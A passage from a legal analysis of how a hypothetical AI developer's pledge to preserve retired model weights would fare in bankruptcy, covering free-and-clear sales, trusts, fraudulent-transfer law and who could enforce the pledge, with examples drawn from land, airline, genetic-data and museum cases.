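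Harrow's lender can also bid without cash. Section 363 in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* normally lets a creditor with a lien on the property offset what it is owed against the price. The lender could therefore bid up to $3 billion for the whole company by cancelling Harrow's debt, and no charity could compete.

An appeal after the sale would probably come too late. Without a stay (an order suspending the sale), a successful appeal does not affect the title of a buyer that acted in good faith. The buyer could delete the old models on the day it received them. The charity would therefore have to object before the second hearing and be ready to ask for a stay within days.

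### Five ways to remove an interest

The trustee may sell property free of someone else's interest if any one of five conditions applies:

1. The law outside bankruptcy permits a sale free of that interest.
2. The holder of the interest consents. Some courts treat silence after proper notice as consent.
3. The interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all the liens on the property.
4. The interest is in "bona fide dispute", meaning that there are genuine grounds to doubt it.
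5. A court could compel the holder to accept money in exchange for the interest.

The first condition would defeat most private restrictions on weights today. If state law already lets a buyer take files free of a promise the buyer never made, the trustee can sell them free of that promise too.

Uncertainty about the law also helps the trustee meet the fourth condition. No court has decided whether a duty to preserve weights can bind later owners, so the trustee could argue that any such duty is in genuine dispute. Law Journal Newsletters (2019) describes a 2010 South Carolina case, *Daufuskie Island Properties*, in which the court allowed a trustee to sell land free of a recorded covenant on two alternative grounds, changed circumstances and a genuine dispute over the covenant's validity. A new kind of right is easier to dispute than an old one, and section 363 requires whoever asserts an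 interest to prove that it is valid. A statute creating weights easements would remove most of this difficulty.

The third condition concerns lenders, not charities. The fifth has produced the most useful case law for Harrow.

### The music store

Kathleen Hiles owned a plot in an Indiana subdivision where a recorded covenant restricted every plot to a single-storey family home for fifty years. In 1976 she got the city's permission to build a music store, and her neighbours sued. She won at trial and hurried to finish the building while they appealed. The appeal court ruled for the neighbours and ordered a permanent injunction against the store. Unable to run her business, Hiles filed for bankruptcy and tried to sell the land free of the covenant.

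Her trustee, Gordon Gouveia, took over the case and lost. In *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the covenant was a property right, not a contract the trustee could reject. The neighbours already had an area without shops, and neither side had any obligations left to perform.

The trustee also argued that the neighbours could be made to accept damages instead of an injunction, but the court held that the law did not oblige them to. Snyder (2013), a federal district judge in California, explains in *In re Hassen Imports Partnership* that the decision in *Gouveia* depended on whether the covenant was "cash convertible", not on what it restricted.

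Snyder's own case concerned a group of car dealerships in West Covina. The city had a recorded right to approve whoever operated them. When the owner went bankrupt, the winning bidder was a company controlled by the same man who controlled the bankrupt owner, and the city no longer wanted to deal with him. The trustee pointed out that an earlier lender could foreclose, which would wipe out the city's right. The trustee argued that this met the fifth condition, because a legal proceeding could force the city to give up its right.

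Snyder rejected the argument because the city would receive nothing in such a foreclosure, and the statute requires a "money satisfaction". She reversed the sale order but stressed that her ruling was narrow. The trustee might still find another proceeding that would force the city to accept money.

Other courts have similarly protected covenants over land. *In re TOUSA, Inc.* (2008), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes a restrictive covenant as a non-monetary property interest that generally prevents a free-and-clear sale. DailyDAC reports a case in which homeowners could still insist that the land next to them remain a golf course, despite a broad sale order.

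Courts still disagree about how easily a trustee can meet the fifth condition. In 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York considered a strict reading, under which the bankrupt owner itself must be able to bring the proceeding that removes the interest. The court observed that trustees could rarely meet this test and that many would then struggle to sell property for a fair price. It adopted a "realistic possibility" standard instead (Jones Day, *New York Bankruptcy Court Adopts "Realistic Possibility" Standard*, 2025). But the dispute was over a junior lender's lien on a hotel, and because a lender is owed money in any case, the ruling offers little guidance about a charity that wants a file kept.

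### The flight attendants' vouchers

Trans World Airlines (TWA) once put flight attendants on leave as soon as they became pregnant. It settled the resulting discrimination suits in 1995 by promising ten travel vouchers for each pregnancy covered. About 2,053 women received an average of 25 vouchers each, and most saved them for long trips after they retired. In 2001, when TWA was bankrupt and nearly out of cash, American Airlines agreed to buy almost all of TWA's assets for $742 million. American did not want to honour the vouchers or answer 29 other discrimination complaints.

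In *In re Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (Fuentes, 2003), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit approved the sale of TWA's assets free of both the flight attendants' travel vouchers and employment discrimination claims. The Bankruptcy Code allows a sale free of any "interest in such property", and the flight attendants argued that they had no such interest because their claims were not liens or anything similar. The court held that the phrase also covers obligations that are connected to the property or arise from it. It reasoned that TWA would not have employed flight attendants, or had seats to give them, if it had not owned an airline.

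The court then found that money could satisfy the claims. A voucher was for a seat that had a price, and TWA had already valued the vouchers for tax purposes. Even a discrimination complaint that sought an injunction could be satisfied with money. In a liquidation, the voucher holders and discrimination claimants would have been ordinary unsecured creditors. Letting them pursue American would have put them ahead of creditors with a better legal claim. Fuentes also gave weight to the roughly 20,000 jobs that would probably have been lost without the sale.

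### Which way a weights restriction would fall

The neighbours in *Gouveia* had a recorded property right, while the flight attendants had claims against a company, so the two cases conflict less than they appear to. The outcome for Harrow's models would depend mainly on which of these the charity had.

If Congress had created weights easements, the charity's position would closely resemble the neighbours'. It would have a registered right to prevent deletion, which a court could protect only with an order. A judge could not calculate compensation, because nobody sells replacement copies of a deleted model and the charity would not lose income, so the fifth condition should not apply.

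Without such a statute, the charity would have only Harrow's promise. A court that followed *Trans World Airlines* could treat the promise as an obligation connected to the weights, approve a sale free of that obligation and leave the charity with a claim against Harrow. The Third Circuit, which decided the case, covers Delaware, where TWA filed and where Harrow probably would too.

Nobody loses money when Harrow deletes a model. The lack of financial loss helps a property right survive the sale, because a court has no sum to substitute for the right, but it makes a contract claim nearly worthless, because courts measure contract damages by financial loss.

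Harrow can weaken its weights easement by putting a price on it. In *Signature Developments*, a Michigan case Snyder discusses, the court let a trustee sell land free of a covenant about who would build on it. The court compared the covenant to a construction contract, for which it could award the builder's lost profit, and noted that the parties had been able to put a specific value on the covenant. The $2 million per model in Harrow's merger covenant could support the same argument. Harrow should therefore keep agreed damages out of the easement and state there that money cannot replace a lost model. Ben & Jerry's merger agreement included a similar statement about breaches of its own terms.

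The broad reading of "interest" may also help the charity a little. Under section 363(e), if someone with an interest in the property asks for adequate protection, the court must prohibit the sale or impose the conditions needed to provide that protection. The trustee has to prove that the protection is adequate. A lender is usually satisfied with a lien on the proceeds, but that would be useless to a charity that wants the models kept. A copy of the models would protect the charity fully. If the trustee argues that the charity's contract is an "interest" so that the models can be sold free of it, the charity can reply that the same interest entitles it to protection, and ask for a copy before the sale closes.

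### What rejection leaves the charity

A trustee who keeps the models for a while may want to stop paying for them. Section 365(a) lets a trustee, with the court's approval, reject an executory contract. *Gouveia* quotes the usual definition of such a contract as one in which both sides still have duties to perform and either side's failure would be serious enough to excuse the other. A contract in which Harrow stores ten models and a charity checks them every year fits this definition well.

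The *Gouveia* covenant escaped rejection partly because it required no future action from Hiles. Harrow's weights easement requires the owner to replace failed copies and prove every year that the files are intact, so a trustee could argue that it is really a service contract. That argument might fail. Hesse's *How Problem Easements Can Limit Sale Rights* describes the court's reasoning as covering even covenants that require the bankrupt owner to perform something, and reports that an appellate panel in the Ninth Circuit agreed with it. Harrow should still put the ban on destroying the last copy in one document and the duties of care in another, so that the first might survive if a trustee rejects the second.

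After rejection the charity can claim damages, but it has lost no money and will save the cost of its annual checks. If it had paid Harrow $50,000 towards future storage, it could claim that back, but it would receive $1,500 if the estate paid unsecured creditors three cents on the dollar.

Agreed damages would produce a larger claim. Suppose a later owner signed Harrow's merger covenant, then went bankrupt and rejected it. The charity might claim $20 million for the ten models and receive $600,000 at the same rate, unless other creditors persuaded the court that the agreed damages were a penalty. The $600,000 would pay to archive the models for many years, but only if somebody still had them.

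### Models that nobody buys

A trustee may also use section 554 to abandon the old models if they are burdensome or of little value to the estate. A binding duty to preserve them makes this more likely, because it adds a cost to assets that would sell for little anyway. The duty would survive abandonment, but Harrow would have no money to perform it.

Abandonment can also happen with little publicity. Early in a large case, the managers often ask for a standing procedure to dispose of minor assets without a separate hearing for each. 23andMe, the genetic testing company, asked for one in the same motion that proposed its auction, according to the court's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors' Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025). If Harrow did the same, it could abandon the old models under a procedure meant for items like office chairs. The charity should ask the court to exclude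 the models, or at least to require thirty days' notice and a chance to copy the files. A trustee has little reason to refuse if the charity pays for storage in the meantime.

Outside bankruptcy, Harrow's lender can foreclose without most of these safeguards. After a default, state law generally lets a secured lender take and sell the collateral, as long as it notifies certain people and acts in a commercially reasonable way. No judge has to approve the sale in advance, so the charity has no hearing at which to ask for a copy.

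Priority would probably decide whether the duty survives, as it does for land. On Snyder's reading of section 363, an easement granted after the loan could survive a trustee's sale but not a foreclosure sale by the lender. A lender that disliked the easement would therefore ask the bankruptcy court for permission to foreclose. A non-disturbance agreement signed by the lender would protect the models in either sale.

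### What 23andMe's customers got

Public promises sometimes influence a bankruptcy sale. 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025. Perhaps the largest strain on the company came from legal claims over a 2023 hack, in which hackers obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers. More than 80% of its customers had agreed to let researchers use their data. After the bankruptcy, about 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts, leaving about 13 million by the sale hearing in June. *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, explains how the court approved the sale of the business, including the genetic data.

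Seven bidders took part in a three-day auction in May, which opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with a bid of $256 million. The runner-up, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up to buy the business. TTAM then raised its offer to $305 million. After a dispute about late bids, the two sides agreed to a final round, in which Regeneron did not bid again.

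TTAM accepted several obligations as part of the deal:

- It would keep 23andMe's privacy policy, and customers could delete their data or withdraw from research in perpetuity.
- It would obey privacy laws even where they exempt non-profits, and would not share personal data with insurers.
- It would set up an independent privacy board within ninety days and give customers two years of identity-theft monitoring.
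- It would accept limits on its own future mergers, asset sales and bankruptcies.

The Utah Attorney General's *23andMe Consumer Advisory* adds that state regulators would be able to verify deletions. The last obligation on the list is most relevant to Harrow because it shows that a buyer in bankruptcy may agree to restrictions that apply if it is later sold itself.

23andMe's customers had advantages that a preservation charity would lack. More than thirty states and the District of Columbia initially objected to the sale, and several could rely on genetic-data statutes. The buyer that made these promises also offered the most money, so the court never had to decide how much the creditors should give up for privacy. Even then, the objectors had little time. California appealed and asked the Eighth Circuit to halt the sale, but it refused, and a temporary stay expired at 1 a.m. on 12 July,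 according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, an account by the company's own lawyers.

### Why the privacy rule does not reach weights

Congress added a rule about personal data to section 363 in 2005. It applies if a company has told individuals, while offering them a product or service, that it will not transfer their personally identifiable information to outsiders, and that policy is still in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing. The trustee can then sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court specifically approves it. Before approving the sale, the court must have a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed, hold a hearing, consider the circumstances of the sale, and find that nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

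A preservation pledge falls outside nearly every part of this rule. Weights are not ordinarily information about identifiable people, and Harrow promised to preserve its models but did not promise not to sell them. A trustee could sell all of the models to a buyer that planned to delete them, and the sale would not contradict any privacy policy.

Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues suggest in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that courts may need an ombudsman where AI systems were trained on personal data. That could bring some models within the rule, but it would not necessarily help preserve them, since the ombudsman's job is to protect privacy. In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, suggested deleting the accounts of customers who had not logged in for years and did not respond to emails. An ombudsman who found that one of Harrow's models could reproduce private medical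 records might well recommend deleting the model.

Congress could write a similar rule for preservation pledges, but it should use a different date to decide which pledge applies. The judge in 23andMe held that only the formal policy in force on the filing date counts, not earlier versions or reassuring statements elsewhere on the website. He acknowledged a scholar's warning that a company could exploit this by changing its policy just before filing. A rule for weights should apply the pledge in force when the developer retired each model. It should cover abandonment and deletion as well as sale, and give an archive time to copy the weights.

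### Laws that bind a bankrupt seller

The 23andMe opinion also suggests that a law restricting transfers could protect weights without creating a new property right. The company argued that a sale consistent with its privacy policy did not have to comply with state laws on transferring genetic data. The judge disagreed, reasoning that bankrupt companies must generally obey the same transfer restrictions as everyone else, or a trustee could ignore the laws on selling firearms, bald eagles and human organs.

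A state could therefore require anyone who transfers a retired model to deposit a sealed copy with an archive first. This would probably bind Harrow's trustee. The law would give nobody an interest in the weights, so section 363(f) would have nothing to remove. The law would have to apply to solvent sellers too, because section 363(l) lets a trustee disregard laws that take an owner's property because of insolvency or bankruptcy.

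The judge relied partly on older cases in which courts had enforced private restrictions, such as a farm cooperative's rule that its board must approve any sale of the certificates it issued to members. Harrow's charity could cite these cases, but the comparison is weak because the cooperative restricted the certificates from the time it created them, while Harrow made its models and owned them outright before it promised anything.

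23andMe also found a way around the state laws. Five states still argued that the company needed each customer's express consent to transfer genetic data. Under the final structure, 23andMe would move the data into a new subsidiary and sell that subsidiary to TTAM. The judge held that moving the data within the corporate family did not require consent. The company could also have transferred its own shares to TTAM through a Chapter 11 plan, so that the data never changed owner. A law about weights should therefore also apply when the company that holds them changes owners.

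### Harrow at auction

Courts have had little opportunity to apply these rules to AI. Chafetz and colleagues list model weights among the assets that a bankrupt company may hold, but note that few AI companies have gone bankrupt. Morgan Lewis says that one of those bankruptcies, Builder.ai's, did little to clarify the law because the case was mainly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims of AI capability. We therefore have to infer what might happen at Harrow's auction from cases about land, airlines and genetic data.

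Suppose first that nobody raises preservation until late in the case. A competitor bids $2.2 billion for everything Harrow owns and plans to delete the ten old models. Another developer bids $2.15 billion and would keep them. Harrow owes its lender $3 billion, so neither bid would repay the debt in full, and the sale will probably need the lender's consent. The lender prefers the extra $50 million.

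The charity objects at the second hearing, relying on its contract with Harrow. The judge finds that state law would not hold a buyer to that contract and approves a sale free of it. The competitor closes the purchase the following week and deletes the files. The charity can file a claim, but the lender is still owed $800 million and has security over everything Harrow had, so the charity will probably receive nothing.

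Now suppose that the charity has prepared for this. Before the first hearing, it asks Harrow and the lender to put the following term in the draft agreement that all bidders receive:

> Before closing, the seller shall deliver to the archive two encrypted copies of each retired model, with the code needed to run it and a permanent licence to keep and study them. The archive shall keep the copies sealed for ten years. Neither the seller nor the buyer shall delete a retired model until the archive confirms that its copies are complete.

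Every bidder now competes on the same terms, so the managers don't have to compare a promise with a sum of money. The competitor still wants the newest model, but it lowers its bid by $1 million because it will no longer be the only holder of the old ones. The archive's donors pay the estate $2 million for the copies. The creditors receive $2.201 billion, $1 million more than before, so the managers' duty to raise money now gives them a reason to preserve the models.

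This works because Harrow can sell the same weights twice. But if the competitor would pay $30 million extra to be the only holder, the donors would have to offer more than that or persuade the lender to accept less. A longer seal might reduce that premium, since most of what old weights reveal about newer models loses its value within a few years.

The charity would have to act quickly. 23andMe proposed its bidding rules on 24 March, opened the auction on 14 May and had a signed sale order by 27 June. If the charity began looking for donors, drives and a lawyer only when it learned of Harrow's bankruptcy, it might miss the first hearing. It would do better to agree the wording with Harrow's lender years earlier, when the lender signs the non-disturbance agreement and still expects to be repaid.

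## Whether creditors could reach weights held in trust or on deposit

If an independent trustee or archive already has a copy of Harrow's models, it does not need to buy one at the auction. A bankruptcy trustee can sell only what belongs to the estate, and a copy that Harrow gave away years earlier is ordinarily not part of it. Creditors may still argue that Harrow never really gave the copy away, or that it did so too late and for too little in return. If the holder of the copy goes bankrupt, its own creditors may try to take the copy.

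### Legal title without the benefit

Under section 541(d) of the Bankruptcy Code, if a bankrupt company has legal title to property but no right to benefit from it, the estate gets only the legal title. For example, if Harrow were trustee of a scholarship fund, the bank account would be in Harrow's name, but Harrow's creditors could not take the money.

In *Salisbury v. Ameritrust Texas, N.A. (In re Bishop College)* (1993), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas applied this principle to charitable trusts. Two former students of Bishop College, a private college in Dallas, had left money in trust with a bank, which was to pay the college the income every year. The college filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and closed in August 1988, and the bank stopped paying. To pay creditors, the college's bankruptcy trustee demanded the income and the capital, which came to about $133,000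 by 1992.

The trustee argued that the college was entitled to the money because it still existed as a legal entity. The court disagreed, because a college that no longer taught anyone could not carry out the donors' educational purpose, and bankruptcy gave the trustee no greater rights than the college had. The bank, which planned to fund scholarships for minority students at another university, was free to ask a Texas court to redirect the money under cy pres.

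Harrow's trust would be more exposed than the Bishop College trusts in one respect. The former students owed the college's creditors nothing, whereas Harrow would be giving away property that its creditors might otherwise have received.

Section 541(c) generally defeats clauses that take property away because of insolvency or bankruptcy, so Harrow can't rely on a contract that lets it keep every copy for now and passes the weights to a museum if it becomes insolvent. It has to complete the gift beforehand.

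### Proving that the trust exists

Anyone who claims that a bankrupt company holds property in trust has to prove it. *In re Catholic Diocese of Wilmington, Inc.* (2010), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, concerned a pooled investment account of about $120 million. The debtor, the company that ran the diocese's affairs, managed the account. About $75 million of it supposedly belonged to parishes, schools and other Catholic bodies, but a committee of people with sexual abuse claims argued that all of it belonged to the estate.

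The court found that the company held the investors' money in trust, even though most of them had no written agreement, because everyone had always treated the money as the investors'. But the investors also had to trace it. Their deposits had gone into the general bank account that the company used to pay wages and electricity bills, and even its careful bookkeeping could not show which dollars in the account were theirs.

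When trust money is mixed with other money in an account, courts usually limit the claim to the lowest balance the account later reached. If $100 of trust money goes into a company's account and the balance then falls to $30, the claimant can recover only $30, even if the company later deposits more. The investors failed this test and lost their claim to the account, except for St. Ann's, a parish with about $1.6 million invested, which had a written trust agreement and could trace its funds.

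Copies of a model are interchangeable. If Harrow acted as its own trustee and kept the trust's files beside its own in one cloud account, both sets would have the same hashes, and if someone deleted one set, nobody could prove whose had survived. An independent trustee avoids this problem by holding particular drives, whose serial numbers the trust document can list. Encrypting the trust's copy with a separate key also distinguishes it, because the encrypted files have different hashes.

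Creditors can challenge even an old trust. The Archdiocese of Portland, Oregon, filed for bankruptcy in 2004 and said it held a $36 million endowment fund, set up in 1981, in charitable trust. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Oregon, the archdiocese's opponents argued that the fund belonged to the bankruptcy estate or, failing that, that the estate owned the archdiocese's beneficial interest in the fund and some of its powers over it. If Harrow kept a power to take its models back, a bankruptcy trustee would try to use it, so Harrow's trust document gives Harrow no such power.

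### Detroit's art collection

When Detroit went bankrupt, the most valuable property it might have held in trust was the collection of the Detroit Institute of Arts. Several creditors, and at times the city itself, argued that the city owned important works outright and could sell them. Michigan's attorney general and the museum replied that the city held the art in trust for the public.

*Supplemental Opinion Regarding Plan Confirmation, Approving Settlements, and Approving Exit Financing* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2014) sets out the evidence on both sides. In 1919 the museum's predecessor transferred its building and art to the city under a state law that required the city to use them "faithfully" for the museum's purposes. Minutes from January 1920 record the predecessor's trustees saying that this law ruled out any other use. The creditors could point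 to the museum's then-current operating agreement, under which the city kept title to and ownership of the art collection.

The parties settled in what became known as the grand bargain. Charitable foundations pledged $366 million over twenty years, and the museum committed to raise another $100 million from its own supporters over the same period. The state paid $194.8 million at once, which the city and state valued as equal to $350 million over twenty years. The parties' usual total of $816 million includes the $350 million figure. All the money went to the city's two pension funds.

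In return, the city transferred all its rights in the art to the museum, which now holds the collection in a perpetual charitable trust for the people of Detroit and Michigan, free of any claim by the city's creditors. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pensions but still lost more than half of their annual cost-of-living increases. Other city retirees lost 4.5% of their pensions and all of those increases.

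Judge Steven Rhodes thought the attorney general and the museum "would almost certainly prevail" if ownership went to trial. But a trial would have taken years, and the city needed to recover quickly. The donors therefore paid partly for certainty in a dispute that the museum would probably have won.

Harrow's supporters would be in a weaker position. Michigan law does not let creditors seize a city's property, so Detroit's creditors could not have taken the art even if the city owned it outright, whereas Harrow's lender could take the company's models. Rhodes also considered the museum essential to Detroit's recovery, while a buyer could run Harrow's business without ten retired models. But the 1919 law and the minutes were useful because they dated from long before anyone wanted to sell the art. Harrow could create similar evidence by having its board record the transfer and by not listing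 the trust's copies as assets in its accounts.

### A museum that owned its own collection

The English pottery maker Josiah Wedgwood and Sons gave its historic collection to a separate charity to protect it from the risks of the business. The High Court of Justice's *Young & Anor v HM Attorney General & Ors* (2011) describes how this failed. In 1964, after its bankers had released their security, Wedgwood handed over one vase as a symbolic delivery of the whole collection. The recipients accepted it for a new charitable company, Wedgwood Museum Trust Limited. Wedgwood told its shareholders that the collection would be permanent and that nobody could sell it, but the deed included neither term and named the museum company as the beneficiary.

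The arrangement caused no trouble for decades because Wedgwood paid the museum's costs. After a later takeover, the museum's staff became employees of the museum company, which joined the group's pension scheme. Civil Society's *High Court to decide if Wedgwood Museum collection is protected from administrators* reports that five of the scheme's 7,000 members worked for the museum.

The rest of the Wedgwood group became insolvent in 2009, leaving the museum company as the last employer in the pension scheme. The museum's share of the deficit, counting only its own employees, would have been about £100,000. But under pension rules that nobody could have foreseen in 1964, the last employer apparently owed the whole deficit of £134.7 million, and the museum company became insolvent too.

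The attorney general argued that the museum company held the collection on a special charitable trust because everyone had intended the collection to be permanent. Judge Purle accepted that the witnesses were honest but found that the donors had given the collection to the company outright, despite the word "trust" in its name. The company's constitution restricted sales from the collection, but the restriction stopped applying on insolvency, which Purle called the "critical difference between a charitable company and a charitable trust".

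The collection, worth between £11.5 million and £18 million, was therefore available to creditors, although it would have covered at most 13% of the deficit. The administrators hoped to raise money equal to its value without selling it piece by piece. According to Civil Society's *High Court says Wedgwood Museum collection can be sold*, they held talks with the Heritage Lottery Fund, the V&A Museum and members of the Wedgwood family. Benefactors eventually bought the collection, and it remained at the museum in Barlaston.

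Probate & Property (2024) says that American courts broadly protect restricted gifts from the creditors of the charity that received them, but that the position for unrestricted property is unclear at best. The American Bankruptcy Institute's case summary *Diocese of Buffalo, In re* (2025) describes a court refusing to let the diocese use money from the sale of a seminary to fund a settlement in its bankruptcy, because donors had given the funds for permanent seminary use. The judge in the Wedgwood case found no restriction on the donors' gifts to the museum, so an American court might have reached the same result.

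### If the trustee or the archive fails

If Harrow gives an archive its drives outright, as the deposit agreement provides, they become part of the archive's general property, like the Wedgwood collection. A lawsuit or pension debt that has nothing to do with AI could then put them up for sale. Harrow can reduce this risk by adding one sentence to the deed:

> The archive holds the drives and the licence as trustee, for education and science, and not as part of its own assets.

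If the archive then went bankrupt, section 541(d) would keep the models from its ordinary creditors, and a court could appoint another trustee. Changes of trustee are common in long-lived trusts. The Bishop College trusts, for example, continued through two changes of their trustee's name and a transfer to a related company between 1984 and 1990.

The trust wording also fixes a weakness in the deposit agreement, which requires a failing archive to pass the drives it holds to another archive. If the archive owned the drives, its bankruptcy trustee could invoke section 541(c) against a term that took them away because of insolvency. An archive that only holds the drives in trust has no ownership of its own for that term to take away.

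Property held in trust is still liable for some debts. A trustee that properly spends money on the trust's business can generally reimburse itself from the trust's property, and unpaid suppliers can sometimes use the trustee's right to claim that property themselves. If the Wedgwood collection had been held in trust, the High Court would have had to consider such claims. If Harrow's trustee rented $500,000 of processors for researchers and could not pay the bill, the supplier might claim the trust's money and even its drives. The trustee should therefore do little except store the models, and a separate organisation should sign the research contracts.

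In the United States, creditors generally cannot force a non-profit into bankruptcy, although they can sue it and seize what it owns. If a tax-exempt charity files for bankruptcy, section 541(f) of the Bankruptcy Code lets its property pass to an ordinary company only on the conditions that would have applied outside bankruptcy. If state law required the attorney general's approval before an archive sold its models to a developer, a bankruptcy trustee would need that approval too.

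ABI calls the fate of a bankrupt charity's endowment a "gray area" and contrasts Bishop College with a Connecticut hospital case in which the people handling the bankruptcy did get to use some income. Brody (2005) warns that when courts protect charities' assets too readily, they encourage people to think of charitable property as public. Her warning is fair where suppliers gave an archive credit in good faith. It applies less to models that Harrow placed there under a written trust, because the archive never owned them and a careful supplier could have asked to see the deed.

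The failure of one key holder would do less damage, since the other two can still recover the key.

### Gifts that a court can undo

Harrow's own creditors can attack even a genuine trust if Harrow made the transfer too close to bankruptcy. The rule dates to an English statute of 1570. Under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, a bankruptcy trustee can undo a transfer the company made in the two years before filing, on either of two grounds.

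One ground is **actual intent** to hinder, delay or defraud creditors, including those who lent money only later. Preserving models for historians is not such an intent, but the arrangements in Harrow's plan are meant to survive its bankruptcy, and a careless email could make this sound like a plan to cheat the lender. In 1964 Wedgwood wanted to insulate its collection from the company's trading risks. If a developer gave the same reason when it was about to run out of money, that statement would be its creditors' best evidence of intent. Harrow's best answer is that it left the originals for its creditors.

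The other ground requires no bad intent. The trustee must show that the company received less than reasonably equivalent value and was in financial trouble. The second requirement is met if the transfer left the company insolvent or with unreasonably little capital, or if the company expected debts it could not pay. If a company owes $100 million, has assets worth $80 million and gives $1 million to a museum, its creditors are $1 million worse off, even if the museum is a good cause.

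Most states have similar fraudulent-transfer laws, as ABI's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* explains. A bankruptcy trustee can also use these laws, which usually cover transfers going back four years.

The U.S. *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* protects many charitable gifts from challenge on the second ground. It covers gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and larger ones that fit the donor's usual practice, but only if a natural person gives them as cash or financial instruments. Harrow is not a natural person, so the Act would not protect its gifts to an archive, whether it gave models or money for storage. Models also aren't cash or financial instruments. The Act could protect a gift of money that a founder of Harrow made to the archive personally.

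Section 548 also has a ten-year look-back period for transfers to a trust that benefits the person who set it up, if that person intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. Harrow should therefore not keep a right to income from its trust, or any other interest that would make it a beneficiary.

The legal date of a transfer can also be later than it seems. According to the text on GovInfo, a transfer counts as made only once it is secure against a later buyer who acts in good faith. If it is not secure by the time the company files for bankruptcy, the law treats it as made immediately before the filing. This could undo a trust in which Harrow simply declares itself trustee and keeps the files. A good-faith buyer could probably take those files free of the trust, so a bankruptcy trustee could argue that a declaration from 2027 took effect just before a 2032 filing. Handing drives to an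 independent trustee largely avoids this argument, since Harrow can no longer deliver those drives to anyone else.

### What creditors lose when Harrow gives away a copy

An avoidable transfer usually leaves the company without what it gave away, but Harrow still has every file after its gift. The archive would argue that the creditors have lost only the price of some drives. The bankruptcy trustee would reply that Harrow can no longer sell a buyer the only copies in existence.

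The trustee is right that this is a loss, because Harrow no longer has its trade secrets to itself, but the loss is less than the full value of the models. A court should compare what a buyer would have paid on the date of the gift with and without the archive's copy. If the ten models would have sold for $5 million as the only copies and $4 million with a sealed copy elsewhere, Harrow gave away $1 million, and the remaining $4 million is still available to its creditors.

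The terms of the deposit would greatly affect this figure. An encrypted copy that nobody may open for many years keeps the models secret and lowers their price only slightly. A careless deposit that let rivals read the old weights could also reduce the price of Harrow's newest model, and the loss might then reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The trustee might also find a competitor that would have paid $30 million to be the only holder. The archive could answer that nobody was making such an offer when Harrow made the gift.

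Even a small loss can be enough, because section 548 sets no minimum. Harrow would need to have received something of similar value, and the section defines value as property or the payment or securing of a debt, which probably excludes good publicity. An archive's promise to replace Harrow's files if they failed might count, but it could also make Harrow look like a beneficiary of the trust.

The archive has another argument if the lender agreed to release its security over the copy. If Harrow owed the lender more than all its assets were worth, the other creditors would have received nothing from the models anyway, so the gift caused a loss only to the lender, which had consented. A court might reject this argument because the release arguably made the copy available to the other creditors, but it would still strengthen the archive's position in settlement talks.

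### Five years before failure, and six months before

Suppose Harrow files for bankruptcy on 1 July 2032. In July 2027, while solvent, it had given an independent trustee encrypted copies of the ten retired models, with a licence and money for storage. The lender had released its security over them. The two-year federal period and the usual four-year state period for challenging the transfer have both passed. The ten-year rule does not apply, because Harrow is not a beneficiary and did not set out to cheat anyone. The bankruptcy trustee can still argue that there was no real trust, but the written deed, numbered drives and outside trustee weaken that argument.

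Each later model counts as transferred on the date Harrow delivers it. If Harrow gave the trustee a copy of its newest model in January 2032, that transfer would date from 2032, even though the agreement was made in 2027. Harrow could argue that it was performing an earlier binding promise and so satisfying a debt, which counts as value. A court might agree if the promise was a real contract, although a separate rule lets bankruptcy trustees recover some transfers made shortly before bankruptcy to satisfy old debts. If Harrow delivered each new model on the day it went on sale, the period for challenging that transfer would start running as early as possible.

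Now suppose Harrow had waited until January 2032 to give all ten copies to the archive, when it already owed $3 billion and was worth perhaps $2.2 billion. If the lender had not agreed to the gift, the lender could probably claim the copies under its security without proving an avoidable transfer. If the lender had agreed, the bankruptcy trustee could still sue on behalf of the other creditors. The trustee would have to prove only that Harrow was insolvent and received too little in return, and the archive's good intentions would be no defence. A court could make the archive return the copies or, in some cases, pay what they were worth.

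If the claim is worth $1 million, the archive's donors may be able to settle it, as donors did on a far larger scale in Detroit's bankruptcy. But if a buyer is offering $30 million to be the only holder of the weights, the bankruptcy trustee will probably insist on getting the archive's copies back.

A developer that has waited this long should therefore sell the copy instead of giving it away. If an independent valuer estimates the loss of exclusivity at $1 million and the archive pays that amount, Harrow has received fair value and its creditors have lost nothing. Even if the valuation later proves too low, section 548 protects a buyer that acted in good faith, up to the amount it paid.

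## Who could enforce the duty, and who would pay

A copy can be lost even if Harrow's creditors cannot reach it. The trustee may stop paying for storage, or a later owner may delete the originals in breach of an easement. A court will intervene only if someone entitled to sue finds out in time and can afford a lawyer.

### Who has the right to sue

Courts hear a case only from someone with standing, meaning a legal stake in the dispute. The table lists those who might have it:

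| Enforcer | Legal basis | Likely remedy | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of a weights easement | The easement, once a statute allows one; until then, a contract with Harrow | Order to keep or restore the files | Good, if the holder has money |
| Trustee | Ownership of the trust's copy | Return of the drives; order against interference | Good, unless the trustee is at fault |
| Trust enforcer | The trust document | Order to carry out the trust; removal of the trustee | Good, if the trust pays the costs |
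| State attorney general | Supervision of charitable property | The same as for a trust enforcer | Low for an obscure archive |
| Archive | The deposit agreement | Order to deliver promised copies, or damages | Good for its own copy, low for the originals |
| Charity with the Class P share | Harrow's charter | Order against deletion or transfer | Good while Harrow is solvent |
| Ordinary shareholders | Directors' duties | Order, or damages paid to the company | Very low |
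| Consumer regulator | Laws against unfair or deceptive practices | Order against the company | Low |
| Users who relied on the pledge | Contract or promissory estoppel | Usually money | Very low |

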